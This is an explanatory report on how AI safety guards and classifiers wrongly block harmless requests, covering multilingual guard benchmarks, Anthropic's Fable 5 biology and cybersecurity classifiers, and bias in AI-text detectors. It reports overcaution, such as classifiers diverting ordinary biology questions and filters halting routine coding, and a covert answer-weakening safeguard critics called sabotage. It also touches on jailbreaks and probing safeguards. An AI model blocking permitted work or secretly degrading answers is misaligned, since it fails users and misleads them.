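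This seems to have worked for some scripts. In a multilingual test, the smaller guard, with 0.8 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English, 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, 22.9% in Arabic script, and 16.2% in the European group. The rates were much higher in the Indic group (68.5%) and the Southeast Asian group (62.7%). These two rates probably describe only Hindi and Thai, because the published averages match the 17 languages of PolyGuard's public test set, in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one.

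*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the problem mainly to thin safety data, and says that harmful examples make up the smallest share of the training data in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. But its own figures show higher shares for those two groups (28.7% and 30.1%) than for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%). The larger guard, with 4 billion parameters, did only a little better, at 60.7% and 52.6%. Balanced training data can remove a crude association between script and harm, but Hindi and Thai speakers still get about three times as many false positives as English speakers, for some other reason that hasn't been identified.

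### Translating only the user's request

Some guards check each step an AI agent plans to take, such as searching for hotels, reading emails or making a payment, before the agent takes it. They use the user's request and a record of what the agent has done so far. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested whether the language of the request affects the guards' decisions.

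Demirkiran and Ernstberger's benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, contains 1,220 steps, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, from tasks based on 58 user requests. They used a language model to translate the requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left everything else unchanged, including the agent's notes, the proposed action and the correct answer. They then ran 19 guards on the benchmark, though not every guard in every language.

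A guard can change its verdict for reasons unrelated to language. Some models give different answers to identical input, and an extra space can change how a model splits a text into pieces. The researchers therefore included a placebo, a version of each English request in which only the spacing differed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts on the placebo, which could have been mistaken for an effect of rewording. TS-Guard, a model built to check agents, changed 9.3% of its verdicts in Turkish and 4.5% on the placebo, so the researchers attribute the difference of 4.8 percentage points to the translation.

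Each table cell shows the percentage of safe steps the guard blocked, then the percentage of unsafe steps it allowed.

| Guard | English | German | Turkish | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2 / 2.3 | 1.2 / 2.3 | 1.2 / 2.3 | 1.2 / 2.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (30B) | 33.8 / 2.3 | 38.5 / 2.3 | 37.9 / 2.0 | 38.8 / 0.6 |
| Nemotron Nano (9B) | 17.2 / 46.0 | 16.5 / 49.1 | 16.6 / 50.3 | 15.8 / 53.4 |
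| TS-Guard (7.6B) | 7.1 / 10.8 | 10.7 / 13.4 | 9.9 / 13.9 | 8.9 / 10.5 |
| ShieldAgent (7B) | 43.8 / 8.2 | 36.2 / 9.1 | 40.0 / 9.6 | 40.0 / 6.5 |

Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more safe steps after translation, by up to 5 points. The only guards that missed significantly more attacks had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call this a tendency, and it has exceptions. TS-Guard is small but blocked more safe steps in German and Turkish, while Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, hardly changed. ShieldAgent blocked fewer safe steps in all five languages than in English, so translation helped its users. Its absolute error rates are less reliable than the changes after translation, because it judges the whole record up to a step while the benchmark's labels apply to single steps.

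The leading commercial models were the most stable. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same error rates in every language, Claude Sonnet 5's rates did not change significantly in the three languages it was tested on, and those of the Chinese model GLM 5.2 changed by about a point. For most users, the choice of guard matters far more than the language they write in. Even in English, Nemotron 3.5 wrongly blocked a third of safe steps, nearly thirty times Gemini's rate.

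Gemini's verdicts were stable because the record of the agent's work evidently contained all the information needed to reach them. When the researchers removed the user's request altogether, the verdict stayed the same in all 3,660 comparisons. The record won't be enough for every task. A large bank transfer, for example, may be safe only if the user asked for it, so a guard would have to understand the request. The benchmark can't measure how well Gemini would do that in Amharic.

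Across the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, rarer languages changed more verdicts. After subtracting the placebo's effect, the average change was 1.5 points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. The direction of the change was less predictable, especially in Swahili, where some guards blocked more safe steps and others blocked fewer.

### One request for a hotel

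Translation changed the block rate on some single requests far more than these averages suggest. When a user asked for the highest-rated hotel in Paris, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the 26 steps in that user's tasks if the request was in English and 92% if it was in Turkish. Some of those steps may have been unsafe, but an agent blocked that often is useless to a Turkish speaker looking for a hotel. For "Please show me my unread emails", Nemotron 3.5 blocked 36% of steps in English and 93% in Amharic. Translation could also lower the block rate. On one long request, TS-Guard blocked 92% of steps in English and 33% in Swahili.

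In Turkish, TS-Guard blocked about 21 more steps on the hotel request and about 24 more safe steps across the whole benchmark. If most of the hotel steps were safe, that one request could account for most of the increase in blocked safe steps. The researchers calculated their margins of error as though the 589 recorded tasks were independent, but many tasks share a request, and they acknowledge that the margins are probably too narrow. A different set of 58 requests could therefore give noticeably different averages, so a company testing a guard in Turkish needs many different requests as well as many steps.

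Long requests that list several tasks caused large changes for several guards and in several languages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest testing guards on translated requests of this kind, which would be an easy way to find serious failures. They did not test any remedy, such as translating the request back into English before the guard reads it.

The researchers looked for a cause in the agent's earlier notes and actions, which repeat most of the request in English in about 60% of the steps. They had expected translation to matter less in those steps, because the guard could rely on the notes. It mattered more for TS-Guard and several others, which may have reacted to a mismatch between a Turkish request and English notes about it. Translation did matter less in those steps for Nemotron 3.5 and some other guards that blocked more safe steps. These guards may have classified a foreign-language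 request as suspicious when nothing else in the record explained it.

The researchers arrived at both explanations after examining the results, so both explanations still need a fresh test. The experiment may also have created some of the mismatch, because it always kept the agent's notes in English, while a real agent that receives a request in Turkish might write its notes in Turkish.

### Why a few typos mattered little

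Demirkiran and Ernstberger also added typos to the English requests, with almost no effect. TS-Guard changed 4.6% of its verdicts, compared with 4.5% on the placebo, and the largest increase over the placebo for any guard was 1.1 points. This seems to conflict with the Russian experiment, in which a change of keyboard layout multiplied false positives by five.

The most obvious difference is how much of the text was changed. The typos affected only 8% of eligible words and left names, dates and amounts untouched. Readers and language models can usually work out a misspelled word from the words around it, but the wrong layout changes those words too. Even within the Russian experiment, converting text to lower case, which changes only a few letters in a normal sentence, did little harm.

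The guards also had different amounts of other information. In the Russian test, the guard had only the altered request to judge. An agent guard also has the proposed action and the record of earlier steps, all in normal English, and can often reach the right verdict without the request. The two experiments also used different languages and tasks, so they can't show how much each difference contributed. Someone could find out by giving the same chatbot guard requests with typos in 8%, 25% and 50% of the words.

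Light typos can still affect probes, which are small classifiers that score a language model's internal activity instead of the text. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typing variation substantially changed this activity in three families of models, even though the models interpreted the requests as before. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate of a probe on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell by 12 percentage points. Testing the model's own behaviour would not have revealed this drop. The researchers restored the probe's accuracy, but the internal activity remained just as sensitive to typos.

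### Possible causes of failure across languages

When a safety system fails in Swahili, the cause may be the model, the language, a bad translation or the particular request. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. They tested whether chatbots responded safely to harmful requests, so their results may not fully apply to separate guard models.

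Their formula for the probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameter θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. The term β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty that this request has in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. A large τ means that the request causes unusual trouble in a language such as Bengali, after allowing for the model and for Bengali's general difficulty.

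The researchers collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 combinations of model and settings. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though serious mistranslations caused some of the extreme cases. In one, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it. Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, often because the request mentioned something specific to the United States. Culture is therefore a plausible cause of some failures, but 30 cases are too few to show how common it is.

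Models gave the most unsafe responses in English in 22 of the 61 configurations, so rarer languages were not always less safe. These 22 included all 16 Grok configurations, so the pattern may depend on how a company trains its models. The researchers checked whether Grok was failing to understand the other languages, but found signs of this in only 2.2% of responses.

A better safety score in another language doesn't necessarily mean that a model serves ordinary users better. Zhang and colleagues used 315 supposedly harmful requests, but a language model rated 45 of them as harmless or mostly harmless. One of these asks how to prevent criminals from using the writer's credit card. A chatbot that refuses to answer it is scored as safe, although it has failed someone who needed help. Without a matching set of harmless requests, the study can't show whether the models were better at recognising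 harm in some languages or just refused more often.

### Training in 13 languages to cover 100

If translation quality explains little, developers may not need perfect training data in every language. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a guard in 13 languages for use in 100. They started from XLM-R, a language model already trained on ordinary text in all 100 languages, and grouped the languages into eight clusters by how similarly the model represents the same sentences in each. They chose one or two data-rich languages from each cluster, translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into them and trained the guard on the result.

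The larger version, with about 0.56 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 86 in English. In eleven low-resource languages missing from its safety training, the averages ranged from 83 in Icelandic to 86 in Javanese. Bansal and Mishra suggest that a shared script helps, and that Icelandic did worse because its complex word forms break into many small pieces. But a shared script can't be decisive, since Georgian has its own alphabet and scored 85.

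Training a guard on a related language can work nearly as well as training it on the target language. A guard trained only on Hindi scored 84 in Assamese, compared with 85 for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained guard scored 86 and the Sindhi-trained one just under that. The choice of training language still matters, since across 15 Indic languages the Hindi-trained guard averaged 86 and the Sindhi-trained one 78. Training on Chinese also worked less well for Indic languages than training on Hindi, but training on both worked better than training on either alone.

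These results are encouraging about catching harm but much less informative about false positives, which Bansal and Mishra do not report separately. A guard can flag most harmless requests and still get a high F1 if the test contains few of them. The larger version of CREST scored 93 on the collection of supposedly harmful requests that Zhang and colleagues also used, but only 70 on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

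Machine translation also produced the training examples and most of the test requests, so the guard may do worse on text that people write themselves. On a test that researchers collected to reflect local cultures, the larger version scored 57 and the smaller one 69. A developer with no labelled Assamese can reasonably start with Hindi, but will need harmless requests written by Assamese speakers to measure how often the guard wrongly blocks such requests.

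## Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity classifiers

Anthropic knowingly accepted many false positives from its misuse classifiers when it released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The classifiers sent almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results, to a less capable model. Two months later, the company reported that it had cut these diversions by about 85%.

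### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Fable 5 and a restricted product called Mythos 5 are the same language model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of the pair, says Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to build another one). When a biology classifier fires in one of Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice, which Anthropic calls a fallback. After a false positive, the user therefore usually still gets an answer, but a worse one than Fable 5 would have given.

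Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the block is so broad. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and the company's tests suggested that it could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. Missing a single harmful request might be catastrophic. Such requests are also hard to recognise because much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same work can serve good or bad ends. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

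Anthropic could have held back the whole model until it had a more precise classifier, which it says would have taken weeks or months. It released Fable 5 early, so programmers and writers got a better model while people with biology questions mostly did not. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, described the approach as "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, points out that nobody had to use Fable and that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms. Biologists were therefore no worse off than before the launch, though they benefited less than colleagues in other fields.

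Anthropic justifies the block largely by its own estimate of the danger. *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines the later Mythos 5.1, objects that the company disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to check for other risks. The reviewers worry that Anthropic may be too confident about safety, which is a reason for more caution. But without an outside assessment, a biologist whose work the classifier blocks also can't judge whether the block is necessary.

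### Written rules and a safety margin

The classifier is a smaller AI model that checks requests to Fable and Fable's replies. Anthropic starts with a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution, describing what to block and what to allow. It develops training examples from the rules and trains the classifier on them. For the August update, the company rewrote the rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, developed new training data and retrained the classifier.

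This method lets Anthropic correct a misjudgement by rewriting a rule. But the classifier learns from the training examples how people phrase questions, so it may do worse on kinds of language that the examples leave out. Anthropic's announcement does not mention languages, dialects or spelling.

The company also makes the classifier fire on requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this "safety margin" for cybersecurity, where a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. The margin reduces misses and limits jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a request past the safeguards. Someone whose wording gets slightly past the boundary usually gains access only to harmless requests that the margin was blocking. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

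A wide margin probably makes degraded input a bigger problem. In the earlier example with normal curves, raising all scores by one standard deviation increased the share of harmless messages flagged from 1% to 9%. If the threshold is only one standard deviation above the mean, the same shift increases the share from 16% to 50%. This second increase is proportionally smaller but affects four times as many requests. Anthropic has published no test of this kind for Fable, so the size of the real effect is unknown.

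A margin can also grow after launch. When Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique, and the classifier may block unreported techniques much less often.

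### What the 85% figure leaves open

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it said the update had reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85%. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The September description is narrower because it covers only the fallbacks that were easiest to recognise as mistakes.

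If the first description is accurate, most of the original fallbacks were false positives even by Anthropic's standards. Suppose the launch classifier diverted 1,000 requests and the new one diverts 150 of them. Unless the new classifier misses harmful or dual-use requests that the old one caught, at most 150 of the 1,000 were harmful or dual-use, so the launch classifier's precision was at most 15%. This calculation isn't possible with the second description, because it leaves out the harmful and dual-use requests.

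Neither description gives the share of harmless questions the classifier still diverts, which depends on the share it diverted at launch. If that was 95%, an 85% reduction leaves 14%. If it was 20%, the same reduction leaves 3%.

The announcement doesn't give the classifier's miss rate before or after the update. A company can cut fallbacks by 85% just by raising the threshold, which lets through a larger share of dangerous requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Retraining on more detailed rules could well have made the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from that improvement.

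The average could also hide large differences between languages. If 90% of the original fallbacks were in English and those fell by 90%, while the rest fell by only 40%, the overall reduction would still be 85%. There is no evidence that this happened, but some open guard models wrongly flag Hindi and Thai about three times as often as English, so publishing the reduction for each language would be worthwhile.

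Professional biologists gained little from the update, because Fable still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic does not count these fallbacks as errors. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", and the classifier is intended to block dual-use research. Anthropic therefore does not count a toxicologist's legitimate question as a false positive when the classifier blocks it, although the block hinders her as much as it would anyone else with a harmless request.

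### The safeguards in Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers the current Fable 5.2, dates the latest update to the biology classifier to 6 August. The restrictions now look like this:

| Subject | What the classifiers are meant to stop | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Much dual-use work, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | An answer from Opus 5 |
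| Cybersecurity | Offensive techniques, such as building malware or exploits | An answer from Opus 4.8 |
| AI development | A narrow set of tasks, such as infrastructure for training large models | An answer from Opus 5 |
| Fable's reasoning | Attempts to extract it | No answer |

In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool after the release of Fable 5.1. It also called this a 60% drop in false positives, but part of the drop came from a policy change. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 was not supposed to do. Allowing a task reduces blocks even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The September system card adds that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, and that the model's safeguards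 were still more likely to fire than Opus 5's.

The classifiers seem to hinder most scientific work only slightly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks for AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes gaps like this to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The difference is well within the margin of error Anthropic reported for an earlier model on the same test.

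A fallback can still leave a user with a worse answer, and the gap in quality has probably grown. In Anthropic's earlier runs of the same test, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, so a scientist whose question went to Opus 5 in August may have lost little or nothing. Fable 5.2 scores more than twice as high as Opus 5. The test covers more than biology, but the results suggest that the same error can do more harm as the main model improves and the fallback model doesn't change.

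Users may not know what caused a fallback, because the classifiers check everything Fable reads, including attached files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A student could trigger one with a paragraph in a PDF that she has not read. The conversation then stays on Opus until she switches back, and if the passage is still in the conversation, it may cause another fallback. People who use Claude through another company's software get a fallback only if that company has set one up. Otherwise, the request stops.

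Some users are also charged for requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before Fable has produced any output, to make coordinated attacks more expensive. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens (the short pieces into which a model splits text), a blocked request with 100,000 tokens of attachments would cost about a dollar. The company says these categories have its lowest false-positive rates, but it does not give the rates. It doesn't charge for requests blocked at this stage in other categories, such as cybersecurity.

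### Blocks by a classifier and refusals by the model

Anthropic measures refusals by the model separately from blocks by a classifier, though the two may look much alike to a user. The June system card reports "very low rates of over-refusal", meaning refusals of harmless requests. The September card says that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, and a July card puts Opus 5's over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model.

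These results are good news for people who ask ordinary questions about difficult subjects. They do not measure how often Fable's classifiers block harmless requests, because Anthropic ran the September tests on Mythos 5.1, which lacks Fable's strictest safeguards. Even if a model almost never refuses harmless biology questions, a classifier can still divert most of them before the model answers. The Opus 5 results also matter because a biology question that falls back to a model with few needless refusals will probably get an answer.

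### Complaints about Opus 4.7

In April 2026, before Fable existed, users complained that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was blocking harmless work. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, summarising The Register's reporting, counts more than 30 complaints that month on the public page where programmers report problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The complaints concerned ordinary software development, structural biology and teaching material on cybersecurity. Some users said Claude had refused to process prompts in Russian.

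Another complaint came from a programmer who had asked Opus 4.7 to repair files that another model had saved in the wrong encoding (the system software uses to store characters as numbers). The programmer describes the incident in *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor. Opus found more than 160 such files and began fixing them, but Anthropic's filter stopped the work as a usage policy violation.

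Degraded input could explain both complaints. Guard models make more errors on Russian typed in unusual ways. When software reads a file in the wrong encoding, stray characters can appear between the letters, much as they do when people disguise words to get past a filter. But the filters also blocked two of the same programmer's ordinary tasks that weren't about encoding, one to document his work and one to clean up after a software test. Someone replying in the thread said the filters sometimes pass the same content on a second attempt. A single block is therefore weak evidence about what triggered it.

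Like the complaints about Meta, the 30 or so reports can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. They could understate the effect of language, because users who write only in Russian may be less likely to report a problem on an English-language site. They could also overstate it, if people remember the blocks on Russian prompts and forget those on English ones.

Anthropic could settle the question with a small test. It could send several hundred harmless requests through the classifier in English and in Russian, with correctly and incorrectly encoded copies of the same files, and repeat each request several times to measure how inconsistent the classifier is. The complaints are a good reason to run this test, but they do not establish that language or encoding affects the classifier's decisions.

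### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic originally applied one of Fable 5's safeguards without telling the affected users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the first version of the system card described a limit on requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. When a classifier detected such a request, Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful. The company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

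AI researchers objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and the policy researcher Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, with flagged requests falling back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in biology and cybersecurity.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker who sees a notice knows that her wording failed and can keep changing it until one works. A visible safeguard has to withstand many such attempts, which takes time to get right. A hidden one doesn't give attackers this feedback, and Anthropic said this let it target requests more narrowly, with "very few false positives". A spokesperson told Goldman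 that users might experience more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers.

The argument is plausible, but "very few" is hard to assess. At 0.03%, the safeguard would flag three requests in 10,000. If only one request in 10,000 concerned frontier AI development, at least two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. Outsiders would have had almost no way to find out, because people complain only about errors they notice.

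A false positive also does more harm when it is hidden. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the question, try another company's model or report the mistake, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may rely on it. People writing in smaller languages would probably have been least likely to notice a weakened answer, since the quality of Claude's answers already varies by language. Visible safeguards are therefore better for users, even if they produce somewhat more false positives. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development altogether.

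### Who can get verified access

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can type the same question, and no classifier can use that text alone to tell them apart, however good its training data. Anthropic therefore also runs two verification programmes, which relax some safeguards for users it has vetted.

The older program is the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides risky requests into two groups. Requests with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, stay blocked for everyone. Dual-use requests, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test a defence, are open to approved applicants. Applying is free, and Anthropic aims to decide within two business days. The company says it expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. It offers an appeal form, but unlike verification, an appeal comes after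 an error.

Approval covers one organisation's account and doesn't extend to a user's personal account. On Anthropic's own services, only an account's administrator can apply, and the programme requires Anthropic to retain data. When Anthropic wrote these rules, customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services could not join. The programme has since grown, and security teams can now apply for Mythos 5.2 as well as the newest Opus and Sonnet models.

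Approval may not help with errors caused by unclear text. If a classifier misreads a garbled but harmless request as ransomware development, it will presumably block the request even if the user is approved, because approval lifts only the dual-use restrictions. One of the April complaints was that Claude did not recognise approved exemptions when people used it through the API.

Progress was slower for biologists. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said in August that researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to Opus-class models for the time being. The company was setting up the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations. Life scientists can now apply for advanced capabilities on Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers to "vetted organizations".

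OpenAI also relies on institutions. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". This admission is frank but less informative than a percentage, even one as incomplete as Anthropic's 85%. OpenAI offers less restricted access to select institutions that have service agreements with it, after considering their biosafety and security controls. *Trusted access for biology research* lists the uses OpenAI may approve, including vaccine development, public-health work and supervised scientific education. All of them must be "institutionally authorized".

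Neither company's published terms explicitly exclude students or independent researchers, so working out who is left out takes some inference. Anthropic's September system card refers to vetted "individuals and organizations", so people working alone may qualify. But Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* lets people sign up to learn whether their organisation may be eligible, and an earlier Anthropic safeguards plan describes checking an applicant's "organizational legitimacy" and information security. A retired virologist, a self-taught biologist or a small laboratory without a compliance officer would probably find these checks hard to pass.

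A doctoral student in a verified laboratory could presumably use its access, and OpenAI explicitly allows for supervised teaching. A student whose university has not applied would have to rely on the fallback model for dual-use questions. Independent security researchers may have an easier time than independent biologists, because someone who runs a one-person account is probably its administrator and could at least apply.

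Institutional checks are reasonable where a missed request could help someone make a weapon, since a university or company can supervise its staff and answer for them. But these checks also give AI companies considerable power over who can do certain work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes this point about security firms, whose competitive advantage now depends partly on which models they can use. A more precise classifier would help researchers outside recognised institutions only with questions that Anthropic considers harmless. Their legitimate dual-use questions would still go to a weaker model.

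## AI-text detectors and second-language writers

A misuse classifier looks for dangerous subjects, but an AI-text detector can use only the wording, because a student and a chatbot can make the same points about the same book. Early detectors treated plain, common wording as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language often use such wording. In 2023, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of a set of English essays by Chinese students. The best detectors now make far fewer errors, but researchers have tested few of them on second-language writing.

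### How predictable wording becomes a score

A language model writes by predicting the next token from the ones before it. Early detectors ran a text through such a model and recorded the probability it gave each token. From these probabilities they calculated the text's perplexity, which is low if the wording is easy to predict:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)]

N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. Equivalently, one can multiply the probabilities, take the Nth root and divide 1 by the result. Suppose the model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, its fourth root is about 0.22, and the perplexity is about 4.5. If the writer replaces the second and third words with rarer ones, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and the last word stays as likely as before, the perplexity rises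 to about 14.

Language models mostly choose high-probability words, so their writing tends to have low perplexity. A simple detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. Second-language writers tend to have a narrower vocabulary, use simpler sentences and repeat themselves more, which makes their wording easier to predict. Grammar and spelling mistakes have the opposite effect, because a model gives a misspelled word a low probability.

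Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický found in *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) that which effect is stronger depends on the language. English exam essays by Chinese students had a typical perplexity of about 12, compared with about 20 for essays by US schoolchildren. In Czech, learners' essays had a higher perplexity than those of native schoolchildren, about 32 compared with 24, probably because Czech has so many word forms to get wrong. Essays by the most proficient learners of Czech had a perplexity of about 19. As a learner's grammar improves, a perplexity-based detector may therefore become more likely to classify their writing as machine-generated.

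Developers of later detectors more often trained classifiers on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Such a classifier can use any pattern that separates the two, but it may still rely heavily on predictability. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors largely pick up the same typicality of wording that perplexity measures, which would explain why they can share the bias of perplexity-based detectors. But Al Ali and colleagues found only weak correlations, averaging 0.2 at most, between predictability and the scores of three detectors tested on Czech. A detector can evidently work without relying much on predictability, even if many do rely on it.

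### Seven detectors and 91 essays

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The study ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by US eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the US ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

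The 18 unanimous errors show the risk of using one detector to confirm another. If the seven detectors had made their mistakes independently, they would all have misclassified the same essay in at most about three cases. They did so in 18 because they tended to react to the same thing, and those 18 essays did have significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

Perplexity probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Based on measurements by Al Ali and colleagues, and assuming normal distributions, a perplexity threshold that flagged 5% of the US essays would flag about 27% of the TOEFL essays. The seven detectors flagged more than twice that share. They may also have relied on other features, or GPT-2, the older language model that most of them used, may have separated the two groups more sharply.

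Liang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the US essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

The result for the TOEFL essays is the stronger of the two. ChatGPT had written some of the words, so a good detector should have flagged the essays more often, but the detectors flagged them less often. The result for the US essays is ambiguous, because the detectors may have responded to the simpler vocabulary or correctly detected ChatGPT's work. In another test, the researchers had ChatGPT write 31 college application essays and then revise them in literary language. The detection rate fell from as much as 100% to no more than 13%, so a student who cheated this way was less likely to be flagged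 than an honest student who wrote plainly.

There are good objections to treating 61% as a general error rate. The sample was small, and the groups differed in age and task as well as first language. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, points out that the TOEFL essays were all under 150 words and that its own detector was not in the test. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, raises the more general problem that if formulaic writing gets higher detector scores whoever produces it, part of an apparent bias against a group may come from the conditions in which that group usually writes. Exams that prescribe an essay format are a likely example.

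Liang and colleagues compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than the others, even after adjustment for the papers' review ratings. This makes it more likely that language background matters, but the comparison measured only perplexity, not how many abstracts a detector would flag.

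### Fewer errors in newer tests

Al Ali and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the 2023 essays. It wrongly flagged 21 of the TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the US ones. That is a large improvement on the seven original detectors, the best of which had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so the cause of the remaining gap is unknown. In Czech, neither Plagramme nor two detectors the researchers trained showed a consistent bias against learners.

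In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, Pratama (2025) tested three popular detectors on 36 journal abstracts by authors at institutions in English-speaking countries and 36 by authors elsewhere. All the articles had appeared by 2021, before ChatGPT. The detectors' results on the original abstracts did not differ consistently between the two groups.

| Test | Detector | Second-language group flagged | Comparison group flagged |
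|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, English essays | Average of seven | 61.3% | 5.1% |
| Al Ali and colleagues, same English essays | Plagramme | 23.1% | 0% |
| Al Ali and colleagues, Czech essays | Plagramme | 2% | 1% |
| Pratama, English abstracts | GPTZero | 0% | 0% |
| Pratama, English abstracts | ZeroGPT | 13.9% | 19.4% |
| Pratama, English abstracts | DetectGPT | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The differences for ZeroGPT and DetectGPT are only two or three abstracts each, so they are no evidence of bias in either direction. The zeros are encouraging but uncertain, because a detector with a true false-positive rate of 8% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 36 abstracts. Published abstracts have also usually been reviewed and edited, so they may differ less by language background than students' essays do.

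A broader study, *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe et al., 2025), did find a gap. It ran 16 detectors on student essays, and most of them flagged essays by English learners more often than those by native speakers. The effect varied by detector and was usually small, according to Pindrop, the company that ran the study. Among English learners, the detectors disproportionately flagged those who were not White, a difference that averages for all learners would hide.

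Together, these results suggest that the bias has shrunk considerably since 2023 but hasn't disappeared, and that the choice of detector now matters a great deal.

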